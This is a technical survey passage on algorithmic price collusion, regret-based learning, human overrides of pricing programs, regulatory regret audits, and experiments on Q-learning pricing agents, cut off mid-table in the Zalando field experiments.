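When sellers compete on price, a manager can end a price war by overriding one seller's pricing program with arbitrary prices. A person who takes over from a colluding program can also start a price war.

The simplest model of such a market is Bertrand competition. In each round, $N$ sellers of identical goods each post a price from the list $1/K, 2/K, \ldots, 1$. The seller with the lowest price serves every customer and earns that price. Sellers who tie for the lowest price split the market, and the others earn nothing. Costs are zero and customers buy the same amount at any price, so the sellers' profits add up to the lowest price. A monopolist would charge 1. But if two rivals charge 1, they earn 0.5 each, and either could earn nearly 1 by charging slightly less. In the equilibria of a single round, this incentive to undercut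 keeps prices at or below $2/K$, which is 0.02 if prices move in steps of 0.01. These prices are called competitive, and prices well above them are called supra-competitive.

### Swap regret and external regret in a price war

If two sellers both have low swap regret, repeated play also leads to competitive prices. Let $p$ be the highest price above $2/K$ that either seller still posts regularly.

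1. When a seller posts $p$, its rival posts either the same price or a lower one.
2. If the rival also posts $p$, the seller earns $p/2$. One step lower it would have earned $p - 1/K$, which is more.
3. If the rival is always cheaper, the seller earns nothing, while the lowest price on the list would have earned something.
4. In both cases some replacement for $p$ would have raised the seller's profit, so a seller without swap regret has to stop posting $p$. The same argument then applies to the next price down.

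Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, give an elementary proof of this result. They credit a more general version to Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, among others.

Low external regret is not enough. Suppose two sellers post identical prices in every round, following a shared schedule. For every $p$ from $c$ up to 1, the scheduled price exceeds $p$ in a share $c/p$ of the rounds, and it equals 1 in a share $c$. Auction theorists call this an equal-revenue distribution, because every fixed price from $c$ to just below 1 would earn the same against it, namely $p \times c/p = c$. The average scheduled price is

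$$c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{p}\,dp = c\Big(1 + \ln\frac{1}{c}\Big).$$

With $c = 1/e$, or about 0.37, the average price is 0.74 and each seller earns half of it. No fixed price would have earned more than 0.37, so neither seller has any external regret. Each algorithm can follow the schedule and switch to Hedge if its regret starts to grow, which makes it no-regret against any rival. Both sellers do have high swap regret, because slightly undercutting each scheduled price would have nearly doubled a seller's profit.

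In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove a stronger result for logit demand, where the cheaper seller's share of customers grows gradually with the price gap instead of jumping to 100%. If customers have to buy from one of the two sellers, prices can be arbitrarily high without external regret. For example, if a seller's share is $1/(1+e^{d})$ when its price is $d$ above its rival's, the competitive price is 2. If both sellers post 4 in three quarters of the rounds and 12 in the rest, each earns 3 a round on average. Against the same rival prices, a seller using the best fixed price, about 3.7, would have earned 2.5.

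These examples need algorithms built to coordinate. Nisan and Zerah also simulated two standard algorithms, Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader, in a market with logit demand and 15 possible prices. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds a random bonus to each price's total past payoff and picks the price with the highest result. In runs of a million rounds, both algorithms settled at the competitive price.

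Their explanation is that both algorithms nearly stop using an action once some other action has beaten it in almost every past round. The sellers abandon the highest prices first, and once those are gone, they abandon the next highest for the same reason. Nisan and Zerah prove that two sellers using any algorithms with this property post prices within two steps of the competitive price in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Every algorithm with no swap regret has the property, as do all the mean-based algorithms that Deng and colleagues studied. Q-learning agents that give up profit today for higher profit later don't have it.

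Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for mean-based sellers in the lowest-price-wins market. With 20 prices, however, their bound gives no information about runs shorter than about $10^{130}$ rounds, so the simulations are better evidence about runs of realistic length.

### A rival that prices at random

Suppose a manager now overrides one of two sellers in every round and posts a price drawn at random from the list, ignoring the competitor. The competitor's program is a learner with low external regret, and it has full feedback because it observes the manager's prices.

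1. A price $p$ wins whenever the manager's price is higher, so it earns the learner about $p(1-p)$ a round. The best choice is 0.5, which earns 0.25.
2. A price at a distance $d$ from 0.5 earns $d^2$ less. Low regret therefore keeps the learner's prices close to 0.5.
3. When the learner posts 0.5, the manager wins half the rounds at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 a round. Customers pay 0.375 on average.

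With 100 prices and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 152, or 0.015 a round. The average squared distance of its prices from 0.5 is then at most about 0.015, which keeps the average market price above 0.3.

The manager can do better by drawing prices from an equal-revenue distribution. The learner then earns the same amount on average at every price from $c$ to just below 1, and the manager can break the tie by posting 1 slightly more often, so that the learner settles on a price just below 1. The manager's average price is $c + c\ln(1/c)$. The learner earns $c$ of this, and the manager earns the remaining $c\ln(1/c)$, which is highest at $c = 1/e$.

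| Who sets the prices | Learner earns | Other seller earns | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers without swap regret, 100 prices | at most 0.02 together | | at most 0.02 |
| Learner and uniformly random prices | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Learner and the best fixed lottery | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The figures for the two lotteries assume a very fine price list and a long run. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best lottery numerically for lists of up to 200 prices and found nearly the same values. They also proved that, for every list of at least 20 prices, a seller who prices at random is guaranteed about 0.01 a round. This guarantee is much lower than the computed values because the proof uses simple but crude bounds.

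Any manager strategy that earns at least as much as random pricing also leads to supra-competitive prices, and the learner shares in the profit. If the manager earns an average of $g$ a round, the manager must post $g/2$ or more in at least a share $g/2$ of the rounds, since otherwise the high and low prices together would bring in less than $g$. The learner would have won or tied in all those rounds by always posting $g/2$, earning an average of at least $g^2/8$ a round, so a no-regret learner must do nearly as well.

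The manager who draws prices uniformly at random performs poorly when judged by regret. Against a competitor at 0.5, always posting 0.49 would have earned 0.49 a round instead of 0.125. This comparison treats the competitor's prices as fixed, but the competitor would have followed that price down, and both sellers would have ended up earning almost nothing.

The usual definition of collusion does not handle this case well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues quote economists who reserve the term for schemes that reward high prices and punish low ones, and who attribute other high prices to a failure to optimise. A lottery that ignores the competitor cannot punish anyone, and neither seller has to be making a mistake. Suppose the learner has no swap regret and the manager uses the best fixed lottery. Then neither could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm,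 because the learner is already responding optimally to the lottery and, by Deng and colleagues' result, no strategy earns the manager noticeably more against such a learner.

The result depends on how often the manager sets the price. If the manager posts random prices in only one round in twenty, a learner who always posts 0.5 is guaranteed only 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 a round. The argument then guarantees the learner no more than this, which is within the competitive range when prices move in steps of 0.01.

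### People who replace colluding agents

An override can also introduce no-regret behaviour into a market that lacked it. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, start with $N$ sellers whose AI agents keep the price at 1. Each agent's strategy may depend on all past prices, and no seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by changing strategy alone. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who sets prices using a no-regret rule, which the paper calls a defection. The paper assumes that people price this way, based on earlier work on bidding in auctions.

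If the agents respond to any undercutting by charging nothing forever, one defection makes the price fall to zero. But they can also collude with a milder threat. Suppose ten agents each earn 0.1 a round by sharing the market at a price of 1, and all drop to 0.1 once somebody undercuts. The defector can then earn slightly less than 0.1 a round by undercutting the new price, so defecting doesn't pay, but the market price stays near 0.1 instead of falling to zero.

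Agents can keep the price higher still if only one of them punishes the defector. The punisher draws its prices from an equal-revenue distribution with $c = 1/N$, tilted slightly towards 1, and the others stay at 1. The defector again earns about $1/N$ and learns to post a price just below 1. The average price is then the average of the lottery:

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

For ten sellers this is 0.33. Collina and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, no set of agents can keep the price higher after a seller with at most the median profit defects. The proof starts from what the defector can earn:

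1. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1 a round. If they share the market equally, each earns at most $1/N$.
2. Replacing the agent with a no-regret rule cannot raise this profit by more than a vanishing amount, because otherwise the agents' strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The defector therefore earns at most about $c = 1/N$.
3. Always posting $p$ would have won every round in which all the other sellers charged more than $p$. Since the defector has no regret, those rounds make up at most a share $c/p$ of the total.
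4. The others' lowest price therefore exceeds $p$ no more often than an equal-revenue price would. Its average is at most $c(1+\ln(1/c))$, and the market price cannot be higher than that.

Step 2 only requires that sellers earn at least as much with an agent as by setting prices themselves. The bound therefore also applies to agents that meet this condition but are not in equilibrium.

In a finite run, regret loosens the bound slightly. With 100 prices and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret of 0.015 per round raises the bound for ten equal sellers from 0.33 to about 0.36.

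The figure of 0.33 is also exact only if the defector earned no more than an equal share. A seller with the median profit can earn up to $2/N$, and the same steps then give 0.52 for ten sellers. The paper's proof uses looser rounding and gives 0.86.

If the most profitable seller switches to a no-regret rule, the price may not fall. For example, one seller might always post 0.99 and serve the whole market, while the others post 1 and threaten only each other. The seller at 0.99 can switch without provoking anyone, so it keeps posting about 0.99.

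When $M$ sellers defect together, Collina and colleagues no longer need to assume anything about the defectors' earlier profits or the other sellers' strategies. Let $D$ be the average price after the defections. The defectors' profits add up to at most $D$, so at least one of them earns no more than $D/M$. Steps 3 and 4, with $c = D/M$, then give

$$D \leq \frac{D}{M}\Big(1+\ln\frac{M}{D}\Big), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D \leq \frac{M}{e^{M-1}}.$$

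For three defectors the limit is $3/e^2$, or 0.41, however many sellers there are.

| Number | Limit with one defector among this many equal sellers | Limit with this many defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

In a market of ten equal sellers, the limit is thus higher with three defectors than with one. This can really happen, because an equilibrium restricts only how agents respond to one seller changing its strategy. Collina and colleagues construct agents that charge nothing after a single seller undercuts but ignore several sellers who undercut in the same round. One defector then ends the high prices. Three defectors who follow a shared equal-revenue schedule keep the average price at 0.41 without external regret. (The paper has the defectors draw their prices independently. Independent prices without external regret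 would form an equilibrium of the one-round game, where the price is close to zero, so the example needs a shared schedule.)

### Agents that notice the defection

The agents in these results choose their strategies before the defection. They must be ready to punish any seller who undercuts, severely enough to keep that seller's profit down to about what it earned before, and this requirement limits the price.

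Agents that know which seller has defected, and how it sets its prices, can form a new equilibrium without that restriction. They can all post a price of 1 and threaten to punish only each other, not the person, for undercutting. The person learns to post the next price down and wins every round. With price steps of 0.01, the market price stays near 0.99, however many sellers there are. No agent can gain by undercutting too, because the other agents would drop their prices to zero from the next round on.

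This equilibrium is strange for the agents' owners, who earn nothing while the person takes the whole market, so Collina and colleagues construct another for four or more sellers. One agent plays an equal-revenue lottery against the person while the other agents keep their prices at 1. The person and this agent are then in the position of the learner and the manager in the two-seller market, and each can earn about 0.37 with the best lottery.

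Whether a takeover by a person lowers prices therefore depends on what the remaining agents can observe and how fast they adapt. Collina and colleagues argue that an agent whose policy stays fixed after training is unlikely to adapt this way, but that more capable agents might.

### Auditing a seller's regret

American courts usually require evidence of an explicit agreement before they find sellers liable for price fixing, but algorithms can keep prices high without one. Since low swap regret leads to competitive prices, a regulator could test for it. Hartline and colleagues propose doing this with the seller's own records, without inspecting its code. Each seller would have to show that its prices were close to the best response to its market, whatever the other sellers were doing.

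The test uses swap regret because external regret can miss collusion by a seller with private information. In one of the paper's examples, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium. Both instead charge 0.66, but the first seller recognises customers who place a low value on both products and charges them 0.3. That seller earns about 0.178 per customer, while the best single price would earn 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the discount, so it does have swap regret.

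Hartline and colleagues also reject policy regret as a standard, because keeping prices high may be profitable for a seller that takes its rivals' reactions into account.

The regulator doesn't know the seller's costs or what other prices would have earned. The seller therefore records three things in each round: the probabilities its algorithm gave to each price, the price it posted, and its sales. The test then has four steps:

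1. It estimates what each price would have sold by dividing by probabilities, as Exp3 does.
2. For every cost in a plausible range, it calculates the seller's average swap regret from these estimates.
3. It picks the cost that gives the lowest regret, so the seller gets the benefit of the doubt.
4. It adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target set by the regulator.

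If the algorithm gives each of $K$ prices a probability of at least $\pi$ in every round, and the highest price is 1, the margin is at most

$$K\Big(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K^2/\alpha)}{T}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. Take three prices, a least likely price with a probability of exactly 5% in every round, a target of 0.05 and 95% confidence. Nobody can pass before about 4.7 million rounds, because until then the margin alone exceeds the limit of 0.1. A program that changes its price every minute would need almost nine years. For a guarantee that sellers who meet the target will pass, the formula requires 18.7 million rounds. (These figures apply to the 2024 version of the test, which a 2025 paper refined.)

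An honest seller can also fail by experimenting too little. To meet the 5% requirement, it can post a uniformly random price in 15% of rounds. In the shop with prices A, B and C, this costs 0.06 a day.

Sellers can pass the test while charging prices above the competitive level in two ways. They can act as if their costs were higher than they are. If two sellers with no costs both price as if each sale cost them 0.5, customers pay about 0.5, and the test finds a plausible cost at which neither seller has any regret. Sellers can also ignore information that would have led them to lower their prices. Swap regret reflects only the information a seller reveals by varying its prices, so the test can't detect that a seller knows demand is weak on Mondays if the seller never changes its price. Hartline and colleagues accept both limitations, since regulators of human pricing can't see a seller's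 true costs or knowledge either. They suggest that a platform whose sellers enter their costs into its pricing tool could at least check prices against those costs.

The result of an audit also depends on which sellers the regulator tests. In the market with the random manager, the learner has low regret even though customers pay 0.375. The manager's regret is at least 0.12 a round whatever cost the regulator assumes, so only an audit of the manager would reveal the problem. Collina and colleagues suggest checking the less profitable sellers in particular, because low regret among those sellers forces the price down.

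### Overrides in the audit log

Suppose a seller's program passes the test on its recommended prices, but a manager overrides it in 100 of 10,000 rounds. Overriding $m$ rounds can change total swap regret by up to $2m$, which is 200 here, so the average regret of the prices customers saw can differ from that of the recommendations by up to 0.02. This bound is small when overrides are rare, but here it is already 40% of a target of 0.05.

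Overrides can distort the test's estimates far more than they change the true regret. The test assumes that each posted price was drawn from the recorded probabilities, and Hartline and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods for proving that it was. Suppose the program recommends price A with probability 0.9, and B and C with probability 0.05 each. If a manager posts B, the test multiplies that day's sales by 20. If the manager changes 100 recommendations from A to B over 10,000 days, B's estimated profit rises from 0.5 to 0.6 a day, although its true profit hasn't changed.

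A price chosen by a person has no recorded probability. The seller could enter it with probability 1, but every other price would then have probability zero in that round, which would make the margin for error infinite. A single such round would cause the seller to fail the audit.

If overrides are rare, the regulator could leave those rounds out and allow for the worst case. Each omitted round adds at most 1 to total swap regret, so 100 omitted rounds in 10,000 add at most 0.01 to the average. As when Hedge skips the days a manager takes over, this works only if the program's draw doesn't influence which rounds count, so the seller has to record each takeover before the draw. If a manager sets the price on one day in five, the allowance would have to be 0.2, which is too large for the audit to be useful.

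The regulator can include prices set by people if it knows what every alternative would have earned. In the lowest-price-wins market, it can work this out from the rivals' posted prices and then compute the regret of the executed prices. In 2015, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos used this kind of information to infer both advertisers' regret and how much a click was worth to them. Hartline notes in his review that this approach assumes only low regret, not a Nash equilibrium. In most real markets, however, the regulator would need a reliable model of demand.

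A regret-based audit could also conflict with laws that restrict what pricing algorithms may learn from one another. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise laws that California and New York passed in 2025, along with federal proposals, for trying to suppress even implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that for any learner with no swap regret, and a broad class of opponents that change their behaviour gradually, there are games in which the history of play never comes close to an equilibrium where some fixed action would do as well as the recommended ones. In those games, the players' varying actions carry information that is valuable to them.

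The theorem relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show that ordinary price competition creates such information. In the simple markets described above, learners without swap regret reach competitive prices, and a seller could do almost as well by posting one fixed price. The result is therefore a stronger objection to a ban on implicit information exchange in every market than to a ban limited to simple markets like these.

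## Forcing a price on a trained pricing agent

In a simulation, an experimenter can override a pricing program at any moment and watch how its rival reacts. Economists use this test to learn why some trained programs keep prices high. Most of the programs they test use Q-learning, which has no regret guarantee in a pricing game. Its convergence theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules, but a rival that is still learning keeps changing them. Once the program stops experimenting, it is also deterministic, so a hostile opponent can make its regret grow linearly. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, add that there is little evidence that sellers use Q-learning widely.

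### A forced price cut

The standard test comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1+e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}}.$$

Each seller earns 0.22 a round at the competitive price of about 1.47, and 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.92. The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each program's state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table has 225 states and 3,375 entries.

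During training, each program picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$. With $\beta = 4\times10^{-6}$, this probability is still 2% after a million rounds. Training ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Over 1,000 runs, the average final profit was 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

The experimenter then forces one program to charge a lower price for a single round, after which both programs choose their own prices again. The override changes the state, and the rival's table already contains a price for every state, so the rival can respond in the next round without further learning. Calvano and colleagues found that the rival cuts its own price, and that both prices then climb back.

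Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. They forced one agent in each pair to charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from 1.78. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. The forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

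Such a cut can lose a seller more than it gains. Under the profit formula, two sellers who both charge 1.78 earn 0.32 each per round. If one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises to 0.35 for that round. If both then charge 1.47 in the next round, each earns 0.22. That is 0.10 less than before the cut, a loss about three times the 0.03 gain.

How prices recover after the cut varies between simulations. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), one round of punishment follows the cut, and the programs then match each other's prices and raise them in small steps. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), both programs switch to low prices whether demand is strong or weak, and later switch back abruptly.

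### Why a price war looks like collusion

If a rival punishes every price cut, a seller that keeps its price high may be making its best available choice rather than failing to optimise. Calvano and colleagues therefore treat the response to the forced cut as evidence of genuine collusion. They also found that in about half the runs, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path of prices they charged. Averaged over all runs, the programs gave up only 0.2% of their possible payoff.

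Punishment should deter a program less if the program gives little weight to future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain did fall, from 85% to 16%. But it rose slightly when they lowered the factor further, which this explanation does not predict. They suspect that the discount factor also affects how fast the programs learn.

Q-learning can also produce high prices when punishment is impossible. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) discusses programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a rival's price cut but may still end up charging more than the competitive price. Economists call this spurious collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite another possible cause of high prices, from Banchio and Mantegazza: two programs that learn together make correlated errors when they estimate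 what their prices earn.

### Forced increases and permanent prices

If the programs really punish cheating, their responses to other forced prices should fit that explanation too. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and tried four kinds of override, averaging the results for each over 80 runs.

| What the experimenter forces | What happens |
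|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges less for one round | Seller 2 cuts its price, then both return gradually |
| Seller 1 charges more for one round | Seller 2 also cuts its price |
| Seller 1 charges more while seller 2 has to hold its price | Seller 1 then drops below its original price |
| Seller 1 stays just above the competitive price permanently | Seller 2 cuts its price too little and loses most of the market |

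Seller 2 had no obvious reason to cut its price when seller 1 charged more, because it would have won customers without a cut. Grondin and colleagues suspect that the programs have simply learned to drift back to their usual prices after a disturbance. They also warn that such programs are easy to fool.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same reaction when they forced one price up to the monopoly level. The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51. They credit Epivent and Lambin with the original finding.

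A pricing rule that reacts this way can still deter price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 if they both charged 1.78 or both charged 1.47 in the previous round, and otherwise charge 1.47. A forced increase then triggers a one-round price war, just as a cut does. The rule still deters cuts because a seller that cuts its price gains 0.03 in that round and loses 0.10 in the next.

Two other tests are harder to reconcile with deterrence. First, in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every possible starting pair of prices eventually led to the same resting pattern. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, so their return is not evidence of deterrence. Second, the programs punish a one-round price cut but not the most profitable long-run deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed that deviation against each trained program and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. In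 all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by switching to it.

That result is hard to reconcile with the best replies that Calvano and colleagues found in half their runs. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed two million rounds and restarted them from random prices every 10,000 rounds. Only five pairs followed the original procedure.

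The high prices also depend on which programs trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13%. A program that had learned a general rule for punishing price cuts should have kept more of that price increase when matched with a program it hadn't trained with.

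### The same test on a Hedge seller

Hedge does not keep a table of replies to yesterday's prices, and its weights give a price cut the rival made yesterday no more influence than one made in the first week.

Take a Hedge seller with 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, and scale profits to lie between 0 and 1. The step size is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln 15/10{,}000} \approx 0.047$, and the ratio of the weights of prices $a$ and $b$ is

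$$\frac{w_t(a)}{w_t(b)} = \exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big(r_s(a)-r_s(b)\big)\Big).$$

In any round, $r_s(a)-r_s(b)$ lies between −1 and 1. Forcing the rival's price for one round can therefore change the sum by at most 2, and the ratio by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta} \approx 1.098$.

The change is far smaller in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Two Hedge sellers would probably settle near the competitive price there, as they did in Nisan and Zerah's simulations, so suppose instead that the rival has charged a fixed 1.93 for 5,000 rounds. Hedge's average price is then 1.66, close to the best reply. If the experimenter now forces the rival down to 1.47, Hedge responds as follows:

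| Length of the override | Fall in Hedge's average price |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.00002 |
| 100 rounds | 0.002 |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.02 |
| 2,200 rounds | 0.04, or one step on the price list |

The trained Q-learning programs cut their prices by 0.30 after a single round. Hedge gradually lowers its price during a long override because lower prices now earn more, not to punish the rival. If the rival goes back to 1.93, Hedge raises its price just as gradually.

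Exp3 can react more sharply, because it divides the observed loss by the probability of the price it posted. Its step size here is about 0.006. If Exp3 posts a price with a probability of 1%, a forced cut by the rival can raise that price's estimated loss by 100, which divides its weight by up to $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$. At a probability of 0.1%, the factor is about 400. But Exp3 rarely posts such unlikely prices, so its average price barely moves. For a price with a probability of 80%, the weight changes by less than 1%.

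### Adversarial collusion

A competitor can influence a trained program without access to it, by choosing its own prices carefully. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, tested this on three Q-learning programs from earlier work by Tesauro and Kephart, by Klein, and by Calvano and colleagues. Costs are zero, and prices range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04. The targeted program has finished learning, so it always responds to the same pair of prices with the same price.

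1. The attacker varies its own price and records the victim's replies, until it has seen every pair of prices it can reach. This took at most 1,753 rounds.
2. It treats the pairs of prices as points on a map, with an arrow to each pair that can come next.
3. It finds the loop on this map with the highest average profit, steers the market there and repeats the loop indefinitely.

An attacker that maximises only its own profit can ruin the victim, whose owner will then probably retrain it or switch it off. Rocher and colleagues therefore also let the attacker maximise the average of both sellers' profits, so that the owner has no reason to intervene. They call this adversarial collusion. It needs no agreement, and the victim's owner may not know about it.

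| Program attacked | Profits of two copies | Selfish attack: victim, attacker | Adversarial collusion: each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091, 0.091 | 0, 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 |

Adversarial collusion produced a large gain only against the first program. Against the other two, the sellers together earned no more than two copies of the program earned against each other. The main benefit of the attack in those cases is that it reaches those profits without training the programs together.

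The attacker can also hide a selfish attack by keeping the victim's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. The attacker still earned 0.360 against the program of Calvano and colleagues, almost as much as without this restriction. The victim could notice the attack only by comparing its own profit with the attacker's.

Victims who retrained their programs recovered some profit, but the attacker could then map the new program and attack again. Over ten such episodes, profits tended to fall for both sellers, and with Tesauro and Kephart's program both ended up earning almost nothing.

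With three sellers, sharing the profit worked less well. A selfish attack on two copies of Calvano and colleagues' program earned the attacker 0.277 and the victims 0.132 and 0.167. When the attacker aimed for high, similar profits for all three sellers, each earned about 0.14.

A no-regret seller would not keep losing every customer, as Tesauro and Kephart's program does. In that attack, the victim keeps charging 0.80 while the attacker charges 0.60 and serves every customer. Always charging 0.56 would have earned the victim 0.56 a round, so its external regret is 0.56 a round. With full feedback, Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds would be at most about 0.013 a round. Hedge also has no fixed list of replies for an attacker to map. An opponent can still manipulate it more slowly, as Deng and colleagues describe, by first building up a misleading record and then exploiting it.

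### Training programs not to retaliate

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) try to remove punishment during training. Their method, CURB, changes the reward each Q-learning program learns from and adds invented experiences to the training data, but it never overrides a price.

The change to the reward is a penalty for reacting to a rival's price cuts. CURB labels a price as a cut if it is below the rival's recent median, and compares the program's prices after cuts with its prices at other times. If $\pi^{\text{cut}}(p)$ and $\pi^{\text{other}}(p)$ are the shares of those rounds in which the program posts $p$, the program learns from

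$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_p\big|\pi^{\text{cut}}(p)-\pi^{\text{other}}(p)\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A program that charges 1.47 after every cut and 1.78 otherwise pays the full penalty $\lambda$ in every round, including rounds without a cut. A program that ignores cuts pays nothing.

The penalty can't guarantee low prices, because two programs that always charge the monopoly price also avoid it. CURB therefore makes price cuts look more attractive. Every 100 rounds, it gives each program five invented experiences in which the program cuts its price, earns the resulting profit and faces no retaliation.

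In the market of Calvano and colleagues, CURB reduced the average profit gain from 88% to 0.3% with $\lambda = 0.2$, and to 0.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$, over 20 runs each. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty alone reduced the gain only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. The full method also worked with three sellers when $\lambda$ was 0.5, and it substantially reduced collusion among programs that use a neural network instead of the table.

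Sivachandran and Paleja prove that when the penalty $\lambda$ is large enough, no punishment scheme of a standard type can be a resting point of learning. The threshold is the range of possible profits divided by a number no larger than 1. When profits are measured relative to the monopoly profit, as in their experiments, that range is about 1 in this market. The theorem therefore applies only when $\lambda$ is at least about 1, and it doesn't cover the experiments, where $\lambda$ never exceeded 0.5.

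They also forced a price cut on the trained programs. Without the penalty, the rival lowered its price too, but with the penalty alone at $\lambda = 0.5$, it didn't react. They did not run this test on the full method, so the results don't show how programs trained with the invented experiences would respond.

CURB would have little effect on a Hedge seller. A single price cut by its rival barely changes Hedge's probabilities, so there is almost no retaliation for CURB to penalise.

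### Which results apply to no-regret sellers

A no-regret seller's regret bound still holds when somebody forces its rival's price, just as player 2's bound did in rock-paper-scissors. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 116, or 0.012 per round on the scaled profits. If the rival's price stayed just above the competitive level, as in the last test by Grondin and colleagues, Hedge would therefore earn nearly as much as the best fixed price.

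Hedge has this protection only while it keeps learning. If a seller trained it in a simulator and then froze its probabilities, the guarantee would no longer apply, and a new rival could cause linear regret, as it can with a frozen Q-learning table.

Low regret alone also does not guarantee a response as slow as Hedge's. A seller could run Hedge but answer each of its rival's first 50 price cuts with a one-round price war. This would add at most 50 to its regret over any number of rounds, so its average regret would still go to zero, but a forced-cut test in the early rounds would show retaliation.

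High prices without punishment can occur with UCB too. Bichler and colleagues describe simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) in which two UCB sellers sometimes tried prices in step and ended up charging above the competitive level. UCB's guarantee does not apply here because it assumes fixed reward distributions, and a rival that is also learning violates that assumption. A forced-cut test would find no punishment scheme in such a market, but customers would still pay more than the competitive price.

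## What happens when people override pricing algorithms

People usually override a pricing program because they think they know better. An override can affect the firm's profit, market prices, and the data the program learns from. Field studies have mostly measured profit, while laboratory experiments have mostly measured market prices. None of the programs in these studies is a no-regret learner.

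### Blocking discounts at Zalando

The best evidence on profit comes from two field experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion shop with more than 50 million customers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report them in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

Each week, Zalando's program forecasts how many units of each product would sell in each country at 15 different discounts. It then chooses discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target and limits such as a maximum weekly price change. These prices take effect unless a category manager, who looks after one part of the range, proposes a different discount and a pricing manager approves it. Pricing managers review these proposals in large batches. An override can only lower a price, and category managers always propose the same discount for every country. Overrides affected about 7% of daily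 prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

These overrides could help or harm. A manager may spot a fashion trend that the program has no data on, but a single discount for all countries ignores differences in demand between them. Comparing overridden products with the rest would not show whether overrides help, because managers choose which products to override. Huelden and colleagues therefore blocked overrides at random. Approved discounts took effect as usual in the control group, while the program's price stayed in place in the treatment group. They randomised whole clusters of similar products, since a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another.

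The difference in profit between the two groups corresponds only approximately to the gap between the regret of the executed actions and the regret of the recommendations, because the program makes a new plan every week and may respond to the blocking.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | the half with the worst predicted effect on profit margin | all |
| Products | about 33,000 in 12 countries | about 650,000 in 8 countries |
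| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on price | +36% | +15% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | −13%, not statistically significant |

The effects are for products with an override. (The paper gives the price effects as 30% and 14%, but these are differences in logarithms, which correspond to 36% and 15%.)

The first experiment was a pilot that included only overrides Zalando's forecasts ranked as poor. The 237% increase looks large partly because the baseline profit was small. With the overrides in place, half of these products would have made a profit and the other half a loss.

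In the second experiment, the average effect on profit concealed two opposite effects. Huelden and colleagues split the overrides using the same ranking:

| Overrides blocked | Effect on profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked half | +10% | −9% to +30% |
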